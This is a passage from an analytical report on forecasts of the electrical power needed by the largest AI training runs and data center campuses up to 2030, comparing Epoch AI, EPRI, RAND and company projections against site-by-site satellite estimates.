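- about 2 million chips in 30 million square feet (2.8 million square meters) of buildings
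- a cost of $100 billion, and income of $40 billion a year
- around 4,000 permanent jobs, plus 14,000 in construction

For comparison, Microsoft's data centers worldwide had a combined capacity of 5 GW at the beginning of 2024. The document described economic benefits in 12 states but gave few specifics. An OpenAI source told Data Center Dynamics that 5 GW was only "illustrative" of the scale needed.

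*OpenAI pitched US on unprecedented data centre buildout* (The Irish Times, 2024) reports that Joe Dominguez, the head of the nuclear plant operator Constellation Energy, had heard that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted five to seven 5 GW sites. Dominguez said that as an engineer he didn't believe this was feasible, and certainly not in time to matter for national security. Another person familiar with the plans said that OpenAI would focus on one site first. Dominguez was objecting to all the sites he had heard about, up to 35 GW in total, so it is hard to say how much of his objection applied to a single 5 GW campus, which nobody has yet built.

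The original Stargate plan didn't last. OpenAI and Microsoft began working less closely together, partly because Microsoft was building too slowly for OpenAI, which turned to the campus at Abilene. By February 2025, Stargate had become a larger program without Microsoft in the lead, and OpenAI was looking for five to ten sites, as O'Brien (2025) reported in *OpenAI is combing through over a dozen U.S. states for ideal spots*. The seven US sites that followed average much less than 5 GW. OpenAI's later agreement in Ohio revives the idea of one enormous campus, but only about a tenth of that campus is due by 2028, the original plan's launch date.

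### Where "1 to 5" and "2 to 5" come from

Epoch AI uses a range of 1 to 5 GW for a single campus in the study's summary and final model, but concludes in the section on local power supply that 2 to 5 GW is feasible by 2030.

Epoch AI gives a range of 1 to 5 GW and a narrower one of 2 to 5 GW. The 1 GW is Amazon's 960 MW nuclear contract, rounded up, and the 5 GW comes from the Stargate plan. Epoch AI bases the narrower range on Northern Virginia's growth, the industry's plans and utilities' statements about sites, but none of these gives 2 GW directly. That figure may come from a report that Stargate would need "several gigawatts" in 2028. If so, 2 GW is the least that Epoch AI expected from the larger projects by 2030.

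Epoch AI tells readers to treat every range in the study as an 80% confidence interval. If the remaining 20% splits evenly, the range of 1 to 5 GW implies about a 10% chance that the most power a campus could get is below 1 GW, and about a 10% chance that it is above 5 GW. The narrower range would imply about a 10% chance that it is below 2 GW, which is noticeably more optimistic.

These probabilities are judgments. Epoch AI's researchers entered the power of the largest campus into their quantitative model as an assumption; the model didn't calculate the 1 to 5 GW from turbine orders, gas supplies or construction schedules. The researchers chose low, middle and high values for each assumed input and fitted a probability curve through them. They also assumed that a large campus would be more likely if total US data center capacity grew quickly. The model then calculated how much training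 the power would allow.

### Why Epoch AI assumed no faster growth in supply

Money was not the reason for Epoch AI's caution. It worked out what powering one H100 would cost a developer that had to pay for a new gas plant with carbon capture:

- **Building the plant:** 1.7 kW × $2,500 per kW ≈ $4,000
- **Electricity for a 270-day run:** 11,000 kWh × 17 cents ≈ $2,000
- **Share of the chip's price:** $6,000 ÷ $30,000 = 20%

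It projected that the share would double to 40% by 2030. A dollar would buy chips with eight times the computing power by then, but each unit of computing would need a quarter of the electricity, so the chips bought with a dollar would draw twice as much power.

Even 40% is probably too high, because carbon capture accounts for more than half of the plant's cost in this calculation, and nobody had deployed it on gas plants at scale. Without it, Epoch AI puts construction at about $900 per kilowatt and running costs at 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the developer again pays double the running cost, power adds about 8% to the price of a chip, or 17% by 2030.

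Power supply was slow to expand because transmission lines took about ten years to complete, new power plants waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and transformers could take two years to arrive. Developers couldn't simply outbid other customers, because regulators oversee what utilities charge. Local politics could also block plants and pipelines, and expansion could slow if technology companies kept their pledges to become carbon neutral by 2030. Epoch AI thought developers could expand supply quickly with gas or solar within three to five years of deciding to, noting that the United States had added a net 250 GW of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010. But it couldn't tell how much the obstacles would slow such an effort, so it "conservatively" assumed no growth beyond what utilities and independent analysts were forecasting.

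Those forecasts were unreliable. The study cites Georgia Power, which said it would need 17 times as much electricity as it had forecast 18 months earlier, largely because of data centers and factories. Utilities forecast the demand they know about, so in a boom their forecasts tend to be too low.

Epoch AI's caution about the grid was justified. In June 2026, Works in Progress put the median wait to connect a new power plant at 55 months, up from less than 20 in 2005. It argued that the country had enough energy but struggled to connect data centers and power plants to the grid. CSIS found that large cloud companies could not get enough electricity even for the chips they already had, which supports Epoch AI's view that power would run short first.

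The assumption worked less well for on-site generation, because a developer with its own plant doesn't have to wait for the grid. CSIS says developers now care far more about getting power quickly than about its price, and gives the example of xAI, which rented portable gas generators in Memphis because the grid would have taken too long. This makes sense if power is a modest part of the cost of a chip that would otherwise sit idle. The climate pledges have not stopped companies from building gas plants either. Google, which has a 2030 pledge, had been the most reluctant to use on-site gas, according to SemiAnalysis, but is now installing turbines too.

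The study's list of obstacles to new power omits labor, which has since become a constraint. Energy Central reports that NextEra has enough turbines for its gas projects but not enough skilled workers, because competing projects are taking its contractors. More money can attract workers from other jobs, but training new ones takes years.

### The range in December 2026

The 1 GW lower bound is out of date. New Carlisle had about 1.1 GW of facility power by March 2026, 19 months after Epoch AI published its estimate, and three campuses are now above 1 GW. The original forecast's 10% chance that no site could get that much no longer applies, and the rest of the forecast should shift upward. The "2 to 5" version is now more useful, although Colossus 2 will pass 2 GW within weeks if it doubles on Musk's schedule. It would then have about 3.5 GW, the midpoint of that range, with almost four years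 left in the forecast period.

No site has yet reached 5 GW, the top of the range. If the record for IT power keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach the equivalent of 5 GW of facility power in spring 2028. The pace of building could fall by more than half and the record would still pass 5 GW by the end of 2030. These projections ignore the supply limits covered in the 2024 study, so they can't show that 5 GW is feasible.

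A campus of 6 or 7 GW would also contradict less of the study than the headline range suggests, because the 5 GW upper end came from a press report about one company's plans. Epoch AI gave no reason why the power supply would be limited to 5 GW. It did base its argument against more than 10 GW in one locality on supply, though Northern Virginia was a poor comparison.

Epoch AI does not appear to have restated the range. In August 2025, it estimated the needs of the largest training runs and cited the 2024 study as finding that continued growth was possible and would require over 5 GW. It did not model supply limits in detail, and warned that its projected growth might not be feasible by 2030. A month later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, predicted that the largest models would need gigawatts of power and that companies would increasingly spread large workloads over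 several data centers.

Epoch AI has become more optimistic about power in general, however. In December 2025, Anson Ho and three colleagues argued in an Epoch AI newsletter that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Since then, Epoch AI has mostly tracked individual campuses. Its projections for them are based on much better evidence than its 2024 range was, but they extend only to 2028 or 2029.

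## Forecasts from training demand: 4 to 16 gigawatts

Epoch AI's range for a single campus was a judgment about supply. A year later, Epoch AI estimated demand again, this time with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for the power industry. The resulting report, EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), forecasts that the largest AI training run will need 4 to 16 GW in 2030, up from 100 to 150 MW in 2025. Epoch AI's 2024 calculation of 6 GW falls inside that range. The new figures also measure facility power.

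### How Epoch AI and EPRI get from megawatts to gigawatts

The total computing in a training run is the power of the cluster, times the computing it gets from each watt, times the length of the run. The power needed therefore grows at this rate:

- growth in power = growth in computing ÷ (growth in energy efficiency × growth in run length)

Epoch AI and EPRI estimated each rate from past data and then adjusted two of them. The last column of the table below shows how much power the largest run would need if one rate varied and the other two stayed in the middle of their ranges.

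| Input | Past growth per year | Assumed growth per year to 2030 | Power needed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2 times | 3.6 to 4.9 times | 4.2 to 19 GW |
| Energy efficiency | 26 to 40% | 33 to 52% | 13 to 6.4 GW |
| Run length | 26 to 50% | 10 to 20% | 11 to 7.2 GW |

The compute rate comes from the ten largest models at any time since 2018. The 33% efficiency figure is the average of Epoch AI's 26% and 40% estimates. The 52% figure adds a one-time doubling from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, spread over five years. EPRI cautions that developers may not get the full doubling, because less precise numbers can make training less effective.

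Epoch AI and EPRI then drew values at random from the three ranges, many times over, and combined them. The middle result was growth of 2.6 times a year, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2 and 2.9. They started from about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025:

- 80 MW × 2.2⁵ = 4.1 GW
- 80 MW × 2.6⁵ = 9.5 GW
- 80 MW × 2.9⁵ = 16.4 GW

The 80 MW starting point comes from a trend line that Epoch AI fitted to the power used to train the five largest models over time, then shifted upward to approximate the single largest. The model that actually used the most power was Grok 3, which xAI trained at Colossus 1 with about 150 MW. Starting from Grok 3 would give 8 to 31 GW, but one unusually large run can easily distort a forecast.

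The five years end in January 2030, and the same growth rates would give 9 to 48 GW by the end of that year. The higher figure is hard to believe for a single training run because it is nearly half of the roughly 100 GW that Epoch AI and EPRI expect AI worldwide to need by 2030.

### What separates 4 from 16

Growth in computing makes the largest difference. Raising it from 3.6 to 4.9 times a year raises the estimate from 4.2 to 19 GW, a wider span than the whole published range, while neither of the other inputs changes the estimate by much more than a factor of two. Because growth compounds, a rate of 2.9 instead of 2.2 times a year, which is a third faster, requires four times the power after five years.

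The low end has more support than the high end because extending the past trend also gives 4 GW, without the three-part formula. The power of the largest runs grew by 2.2 times a year from 2018 to 2025. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) had found the same growth rate with less data. It estimated that training Google's Gemini Ultra, released in late 2023, took about 35 MW, and it projected a 1 GW run for 2028. Two more years at that rate would again give about 4 GW at the start of 2030.

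EPRI estimates that $371 billion, roughly what the largest cloud companies planned to invest in 2025, would buy about 10 GW of AI capacity. At that price, a cluster for a 4 GW run would cost about $150 billion, and one for a 16 GW run almost $600 billion. Epoch AI and EPRI think fourfold annual growth must slow eventually, almost certainly by the 2030s, but they don't predict when.

### Why a limit on run length raises the power needed

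A developer that wants more computing can build a bigger cluster or run the same cluster for longer. Longer runs have greatly reduced the power capacity needed. GPT-4 used about 70 times as much computing as GPT-3, but its cluster was only about six times as fast, according to IFP. OpenAI made up the difference by training GPT-4 for 95 days instead of 15 and getting more useful work out of each chip.

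Training runs can't keep getting longer for long. Chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a run of more than about 14 months would produce a worse model than one that started later on better hardware and finished at the same time. Competition shortens the practical limit further, since a company that trains for a year has nothing new to release in the meantime. The longest run EPRI found among large models with a published training time was 180 days, for Falcon-180B.

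If runs stop getting longer, the extra computing has to come from more chips working at once. The table below applies the formula to different rates, with computing growing by a factor of 4.2 each year and efficiency in the middle of its range.

| Growth in run length per year | Length in 2030, starting from 100 days | Power needed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the largest recent models | 760 days | 2.4 GW |
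| 26%, as in notable models since 2010 | 320 days | 5.7 GW |
| 15%, the middle of the assumed range | 200 days | 9 GW |
| None | 100 days | 18 GW |

The first row is well past the 14-month limit. Epoch AI and EPRI's forecast grows faster than the historical trend mainly because they assume training runs will lengthen more slowly.

IFP calculated that training for 14 months, rather than for as long as GPT-4, would cut the required cluster speed by a factor of 4.4. Perfect use of every chip, which is practically impossible, would cut it by another factor of 2.5. Together, these changes would reduce the required speed by a factor of 11, which would offset only 18 months of growth if training compute grows fivefold each year.

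This argument's weak point is its assumption that companies will insist on the extra computing. They might instead accept a smaller model when they reach the limit on run length. Epoch AI acknowledges this, so it presents the historical trend alongside the main forecast. Efficiency gains raise a similar problem because companies may use them to do more computing, as Aschenbrenner expected.

### RAND's 8 GW and the supercomputer trend

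In January 2025, the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organization, published a forecast by Pilz, Mahmood and Heim. They projected that if past growth in training compute continued, a training run could need up to 1 GW in a single location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030, according to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. These figures imply that the power needed would grow by a factor of 2.8 a year, close to the top of Epoch AI and EPRI's range.

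RAND's forecast assumes one location by default, though RAND added that decentralized training could spread the load. RAND's *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race* later estimated that its most feasible single site, the Rockport power plant in Indiana, could offer 4.2 GW of firm capacity by 2030. That is about half of what the training forecast would put in one place, and the capacity is for the grid rather than a particular campus.

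The same RAND report forecast that all the world's AI data centers could need 327 GW by 2030. RAND derived this total differently, from growth in chip production of about 70% a year. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, repeats both the 8 GW and 327 GW figures in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), but only the 8 GW figure is relevant to the size of a single site.

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues studied AI supercomputers rather than the models trained on them. They collected data on about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025 and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened. The power these systems needed roughly doubled each year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.6 to 2.2 times. They extended this trend from Colossus 1, which needed about 300 MW in March 2025, and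 projected 2 GW in June 2028 and 9 GW in June 2030.

Of these forecasts, this one comes closest to describing a single site, because the study's definition of a supercomputer requires "a contiguous campus". At the ends of the confidence interval, the 2030 system would need about 3.5 or 19 GW. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Government machines were among the largest in its early years. Company-owned systems have grown faster.

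Pilz and colleagues considered a 2 GW campus feasible in 2028 but did not expect anyone to build the 9 GW one. They thought it would run into severe trouble with permits, equipment and possibly local opposition, and that developers would probably spread training across several sites instead. Real campuses have so far exceeded the trend line, which gives 600 MW for June 2026, when Colossus 2 already had about 1.3 GW of facility power.

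The 8 GW and 9 GW forecasts are close to the middle of the 4 to 16 GW range, but the three forecasts are not independent. Pilz and Heim worked on both the RAND forecast and the supercomputer study, three of the study's four authors were affiliated with Epoch AI, and all three forecasts assume that the same rapid growth in computing will continue.

### The 5 GW figure in policy papers

In October 2024, IFP wrote that the United States would probably have to build 5 GW clusters within five years to stay at the forefront of AI. It based this figure on companies' plans and checked it against the growth of training compute. One of those plans was the original 5 GW Stargate, which Epoch AI also used as the top of its supply range. IFP expected the largest clusters to span several campuses because delivering gigawatts to one place is very difficult, so its 5 GW figure is not a forecast for a single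 site.

Anthropic forecast the same capacity for an earlier date. In *Build AI in America* (July 2025), it expected to use a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028, provided the United States made it easier to build power infrastructure. Assuming a handful of competing companies would each need 5 GW, it estimated that all frontier training would need 20 to 25 GW in 2028, spread over several locations. It thought the country would need at least 50 GW for AI in total.

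Anthropic cited IFP as well as its own projections, so the two papers are not fully independent. Anthropic was also arguing for faster permits, which gave it a reason to stress how much power it would need. Its forecast had also changed within months. According to EPRI, Anthropic had earlier predicted that training would require 5 GW by 2027, in a networked cluster rather than a single data center. Even the later date is ambitious, since Epoch AI and EPRI forecast only 1 to 2 GW for the largest training run at the start of 2028.

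### A training run is not a site

None of these numbers is a direct forecast for the largest campus, because a training run can use much less than its site's full capacity. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned supercomputers had about ten times the computing speed that the largest training runs required. Part of the gap arises because they rated each machine by its speed in its fastest number format, although most developers trained in a slower one. But companies also need chips for experiments, smaller models and serving customers.

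Companies may also build more capacity than they expect any training run to need, so that they have the option of a larger one. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle could eventually support one enormous run, but EPRI notes that Amazon may use it for other work if such runs prove unnecessary or the chips there become outdated.

A training run can also be larger than any one site. In distributed training, each campus typically keeps a copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data. The campuses then exchange their updates over fiber and combine them so that all the copies match again before the next step. A 10 GW run could use six campuses the size of Colossus 2 today, or ten of 1 GW each. No single utility would have to supply more than 2 GW, but all the campuses would have to be ready at about the same time.

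Keeping the campuses synchronized is difficult because they have to exchange updates throughout the run, and a delay at one can leave the chips at all the others idle. Epoch AI and EPRI think that signals travel fast enough, in principle, to synchronize campuses thousands of miles apart. Longer distances still make training less efficient, and the developer has to pay for a lot of fiber. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices on tasks, may be easier to divide among campuses because it can use a different kind of cluster.

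Laboratories have already done this on a smaller scale:

- Google trained Gemini Ultra on 55,000 of its own chips in several data centers. The model needed only about 35 MW.
- Google then trained Gemini 1.5 in more than one metropolitan area, according to Jeff Dean, one of the leaders of the project.
- OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025, on several supercomputers.

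Google has reportedly also linked data centers 15 to 50 miles apart. This avoids the limits of a single substation or transmission line, but the campuses may still depend on the same utility and power plants. A developer would have to spread its data centers farther apart to escape a regional power shortage. Companies were preparing for that in 2024. Microsoft signed a deal with the network operator Lumen for faster connections between its data centers, and Lumen reserved a tenth of the fiber that Corning, the world's largest fiber manufacturer, could produce.

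These examples show that distributed training works, but not that it works at several gigawatts. The largest publicly known run as of August 2026 drew just over 100 MW, so lack of power at a single site has not yet forced anyone to split a run. Developers may have kept building larger campuses because, as EPRI suggests, they had not yet used up the sites with good grid connections. If those sites run out before 2030, training demand could keep rising while the largest campus stops growing.

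Even careful summaries mix up the power a training run would need with the power a single site could get. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, stated that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 1 to 5 GW. That range matches Epoch AI's estimate of what one campus could get, and probably came from it. The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), replaced it with 4 to 16 GW. The increase is mostly due to the switch from what one campus could get to what a training run would need.

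The 2026 edition also concludes that projects such as OpenAI's 1.2 GW Stargate campus and Meta's planned campus of over 2 GW in Louisiana are probably enough to support training runs of around 10 GW. A run of that size would have to use several such campuses. EPRI leaves open whether 10 GW runs will be feasible by 2030, even with distributed training.

### Training compute in 2025 and 2026

All of these forecasts assume that the computing used by the largest training runs will keep growing about fourfold each year. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's models that casts doubt on this assumption. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models advanced the state of the art. His colleague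 Sam McCandlish added that people tend to overestimate the figure, as 机器之心 (2026) reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*. The count includes reinforcement learning and other later stages, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum discussion of the announcement.

That is remarkably little. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in early 2023, so most of the 2026 Claude models used less than five times as much. At the assumed growth rate, the largest run by now would use about 200 times as much as GPT-4, or 4 × 10²⁷ operations. They would not need much power, either. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations per second at best and around 40% of that in real training, and it takes about 1.5 kW including overhead. For a run of 100 days:

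- 10²⁶ operations ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ per second × 8.64 million seconds) ≈ 29,000 chips
- 29,000 chips × 1.5 kW ≈ 43 MW

Newer chips would need less. Colossus 2 could power about 40 such runs at once.

The trend may still be continuing despite Kaplan's statement, because he was describing most of one company's models and the forecasts are about the single largest run. In the same forum discussion, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic has also trained three unreleased models since August. The November one has a much lower pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but better data and algorithms can lower the loss without more computing. OpenAI or Google may have trained something larger too.

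However, the known power figures support the same conclusion. Epoch AI and EPRI's growth rates imply that the largest run in August 2026 would use about 280 to 440 MW, roughly three or four times as much as the largest documented run. They estimate that Grok 3 had already used 150 MW in early 2025, so the largest documented figure has not increased since. Some of the gap could be because developers have become more secretive and estimates usually appear months after a run begins. Restarting the forecast from 110 MW in August 2026 would give only 1.6 to 4 GW at the start of 2030 and 3.5 to 12 GW by the end of that year.

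Epoch AI and EPRI thought better algorithms would not reduce the need for computing, because algorithms had improved about threefold each year for a decade while training runs kept growing. Anthropic's experience suggests that a company can substitute better algorithms for more computing, at least for a while. Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains in capability to algorithmic progress, though he still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

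Chip supply may also slow the growth of the largest runs. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than the world as a whole by taking a larger share of it, and Epoch AI expects this to become harder within a few years. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the computing power of the largest run grew only that fast, chips became about 40% more efficient each year, and runs stayed the same length, the electrical power it needs would grow about 1.8 times a year. From 110 MW in August 2026, it would reach about 1.5 GW at the end of 2030, less than Colossus 2 has now.

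The largest campuses have kept growing anyway, so something other than a single training run must be using their capacity. Anthropic expected in 2025 that companies would run finished models in smaller data centers close to customers, leaving the giant campuses for training. In 2026, Anthropic shares Colossus 2 with other companies. A campus that rents capacity to several customers can keep expanding as long as they will pay for it, even if none of them ever uses a gigawatt to train a model.

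## Epoch AI's site-by-site projections, 2025 to 2026

In November 2025, Epoch AI began publishing estimates for individual campuses, which, unlike demand forecasts, can show what companies are building. The first release covered 13 sites in the United States. The total had grown to 86 by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By late November, Epoch AI was tracking 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power.

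Epoch AI estimates each site's current power capacity and its capacity after each planned phase. The largest estimate after a site's final planned phase is 2,263 MW of IT power, for Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin in May 2028.

### From cooling fans to megawatts

Epoch AI learns of most sites from news, company announcements, social media and other databases, then looks for them in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at Amazon's Indiana campus. Epoch AI tells an AI data center from a warehouse by looking for large cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation.

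The cooling units also indicate how much power the site can use, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Epoch AI built a statistical model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model estimates a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area. The rest is arithmetic:

- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

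The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. Their total cooling capacity is 210.5 MW according to the model, and the water flow in a permit document converts to almost exactly the same figure.

If Epoch AI knows which chips a site has and how many, it uses a more reliable formula:

- IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

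Companies seldom disclose enough to estimate a site's power capacity, but permits can help. Diesel backup generators pollute the air, so a developer usually needs an air permit that lists their number and size. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak power, but the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup than that, so estimates based on permits can be too low.

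Epoch AI compares as many of these sources as it can. For the Abilene campus, six sources put each building's facility power at 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

Epoch AI says its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so a site listed at 1,000 MW has about an 80% chance of being between about 710 and 1,400 MW. The cooling model's estimates were 77% to 118% of the reference figures the researchers had for comparison. That is a good result, but they tuned the model on the same data, so its errors at new sites could be larger.

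Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause a far bigger error. Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers at Fairwater for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Its estimate for the building is now 369 MW. Outsiders would struggle to catch such a mistake because Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out.

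### Dates and the rule on planned sites

Free, low-resolution satellite images show when a developer clears the land and puts on the roofs. Once a building's roof is finished, Epoch AI can estimate its opening date by adding the usual time between roofing and operation. If construction has barely begun, Epoch AI relies on permits, company statements or an average construction time. It expects 80% of its operational dates to be within six months of the actual dates.

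Epoch AI adds a planned site to its database only after construction has started, and only if it thinks the site has a significant chance of completion. This excludes most of the enormous campuses in the news. It also limits the projections to about two or three years ahead, since developers have not yet started building most of the sites they will open after that.

Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that developers will build only half of the proposed data centers above 100 MW, and that only half of those will reach their planned capacity. Uptime therefore expects companies to use about 25% of the planned power. That is probably a little low, because a campus that falls short of its planned capacity still uses some power, but developers may never build most of the announced capacity.

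### The largest sites by end-state capacity

The table below shows Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking by end-state IT power. The facility figures use default peak PUEs of 1.2 for Microsoft, Amazon and Meta and 1.4 for the other two.

| Site | End-state IT power (MW) | Facility power (GW) | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 | 2.7 | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 | 2.3 | 2028 |
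| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 | 2.5 | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,632 | 2.0 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,531 | 2.1 | 2027 |

Fairwater's 2.7 GW could be an underestimate. Air cooling tends to have a higher peak PUE than evaporative cooling, and at a peak PUE of 1.4 the campus would have 3.2 GW of facility power.

The order of the five sites means little, because the largest estimate is only 1.5 times the fifth largest and any of them could be off by a factor of 1.4. The top figure is also more likely to be too high than too low, since the site that ranks first among 96 uncertain estimates probably does so partly because its capacity was overestimated.

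In September, Epoch AI projected that a Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, would reach 1,400 MW of IT power in November 2028, and that sites in Iowa, Texas and the United Arab Emirates would reach 1,000 to 1,133 MW by the start of 2028. On these projections, campuses with a gigawatt of IT power will be fairly common by the end of 2028, and the largest will be only about twice that size.

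### Why power grows more slowly than computing

In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the record for computing capacity at a single site had grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. It fitted this trend to only ten observations, each with errors in both size and date. To see how much the errors mattered, the researchers randomly varied the data and refitted the trend 1,000 times. The middle 90% of the results ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold growth a year. Over four years, those rates would produce 28-fold and almost 680-fold growth.

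They also predicted that no site would have meaningfully more computing power than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Campuses in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and at Hyperion would then bring the record back to its trend in late 2027 or early 2028. No other site has overtaken Colossus 2 so far, but Colossus 2 has grown since the summer from about 1.1 million H100-equivalents to 1.48 million.

The record for power has grown more slowly, by a factor of 2.3 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.9 to 2.7. Epoch AI based this rate on six records, from 237 MW at a Google campus in August 2024 to 946 MW at Colossus 2 in June 2026. In two of the six, New Carlisle broke its own record.

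The difference between the two rates comes mostly from better chips. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives 1.4, so computing per watt at the record sites rose about 40% a year. This agrees with Epoch AI's separate estimate that leading AI chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, although the close match is partly luck because there are so few records.

Fairwater shows the same effect within one campus. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026), its first building has 446,000 H100-equivalents. The nine buildings due in 2028 would have about 3.6 million:

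- **First building:** 446,000 ÷ 369 MW ≈ 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt
- **2028 buildings:** 3,639,000 ÷ 1,526 MW ≈ 2,400 H100-equivalents per megawatt

The newer buildings would do twice as much computing per megawatt, so applying the 3.3-fold growth in computing directly to power would greatly overestimate power capacity in 2030.

### The apparent slowdown in 2028

Epoch AI's projections are well below the power trend. If the record kept growing 2.3-fold a year, it would reach about 4.7 GW of IT power in May 2028, when Fairwater is due to have 2.3 GW. Hyperion and New Carlisle, which are expected to set records earlier that year, are also projected to have about half the power the trend implies. When the researchers fitted a line with one bend to the past and projected records together, growth after the bend was only 1.5-fold a year, or a doubling every 20 months.

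Epoch AI calls this weak evidence of a slowdown. Measurement errors alone could account for the apparent slowdown. Randomly varying the sizes and dates to reflect those errors gives past trends as slow as 1.5-fold a year, and all the projected sites would fit a trend that slow.

The rule on planned sites may also explain some of the gap. The data omit campuses that will open in 2028 but have not started construction, and some campuses go up as quickly as Colossus 2 did. When Epoch AI released the database, it found that campuses took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of facility power, so a fast developer could start in 2027 and still set a record in 2028.

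Epoch AI nevertheless believes it has found most of the record-holders through 2028. A multi-gigawatt campus usually takes longer to build than the fastest cases, and its developer has to arrange the power well in advance, so a complete surprise should be rare. Existing sites that grow faster than expected are a more likely source of error.

### How the estimates for Fairwater and Hyperion have changed

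Since the first release, Epoch AI has lowered its estimates for both campuses and moved Fairwater's completion date back. The 3.3 GW in the table comes from Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025), which was published three weeks after that release and described the figure as more speculative than usual.

| Estimate | November 2025 | Latest, July to September 2026 |
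|---|---|---|
| Fairwater, facility power | 3.3 GW | 2.7 GW |
| Fairwater, computing | 5 million H100-equivalents | 4.5 million |
| Fairwater, first building | March 2026 | April 2026 |
| Fairwater, completion | September 2027 | May 2028 |
| Hyperion, computing | 5 million H100-equivalents | 4.1 million |
| Hyperion, first phase | January 2028 | January 2028 |

Fairwater's planned power has fallen by about 18%, and its projected completion has slipped by eight months. The main reason seems to be a redesign. Epoch AI originally expected four very large buildings, but by May 2026 Microsoft had regraded part of the land for nine new buildings in addition to the first two. Epoch AI assumed these would take an average of two years to build and so estimated completion in May 2028.

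The largest end-state figure in the database therefore depends heavily on nine new buildings whose sites were only graded earth in May 2026. They account for 1,526 MW of the 2,263 MW, or two-thirds. Fairwater counts as under construction because its first building is running and its second is nearly complete. Without the nine new buildings, it would have 737 MW of IT power, less than New Carlisle has today.

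The revision for Hyperion from 5 million to 4.1 million is harder to interpret, because the first release gave a round number for the finished campus, whereas the latest figure covers only the first phase. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that Meta has reduced its plans. The first phase's date hasn't changed, but Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) bases it on a Meta blog post, so it will test Meta's schedule more than Epoch AI's ability to date construction from satellite images.

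Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* reports that Meta is expanding the campus to 5 GW of IT capacity, three times Epoch AI's end-state figure. Epoch AI doesn't count the rest because it has found no concrete evidence that Meta will build all 5 GW at that site.

### Five forecasts for 2026

In its first release, Epoch AI also predicted which campuses would pass 1 GW of facility power in 2026, and when. The outcomes below are based on Epoch AI's later estimates of IT power and its default peak PUE.

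| Site | Forecast in November 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | Passed by March |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Passed by mid-June |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, borderline | About 0.76 GW in late November |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | May 2026 | About 0.57 GW |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | Passed by early November |

Three of the five sites passed 1 GW, apparently all somewhat late. The other two are still well short. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts that campus at 636 MW of IT power. Epoch AI puts Prometheus at 471 MW but still expects it to reach 1,022 MW eventually. Some of these misses are delays, while others may be corrections to the estimated size of buildings that opened on time.

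Prometheus also shows how easily a revision can change the growth trend. In June, Epoch AI estimated that the campus had a record 760,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. The latest estimate is 536,000, which is less than New Carlisle had in March, so Prometheus would no longer count as one of the ten records behind the 3.3-fold growth rate.

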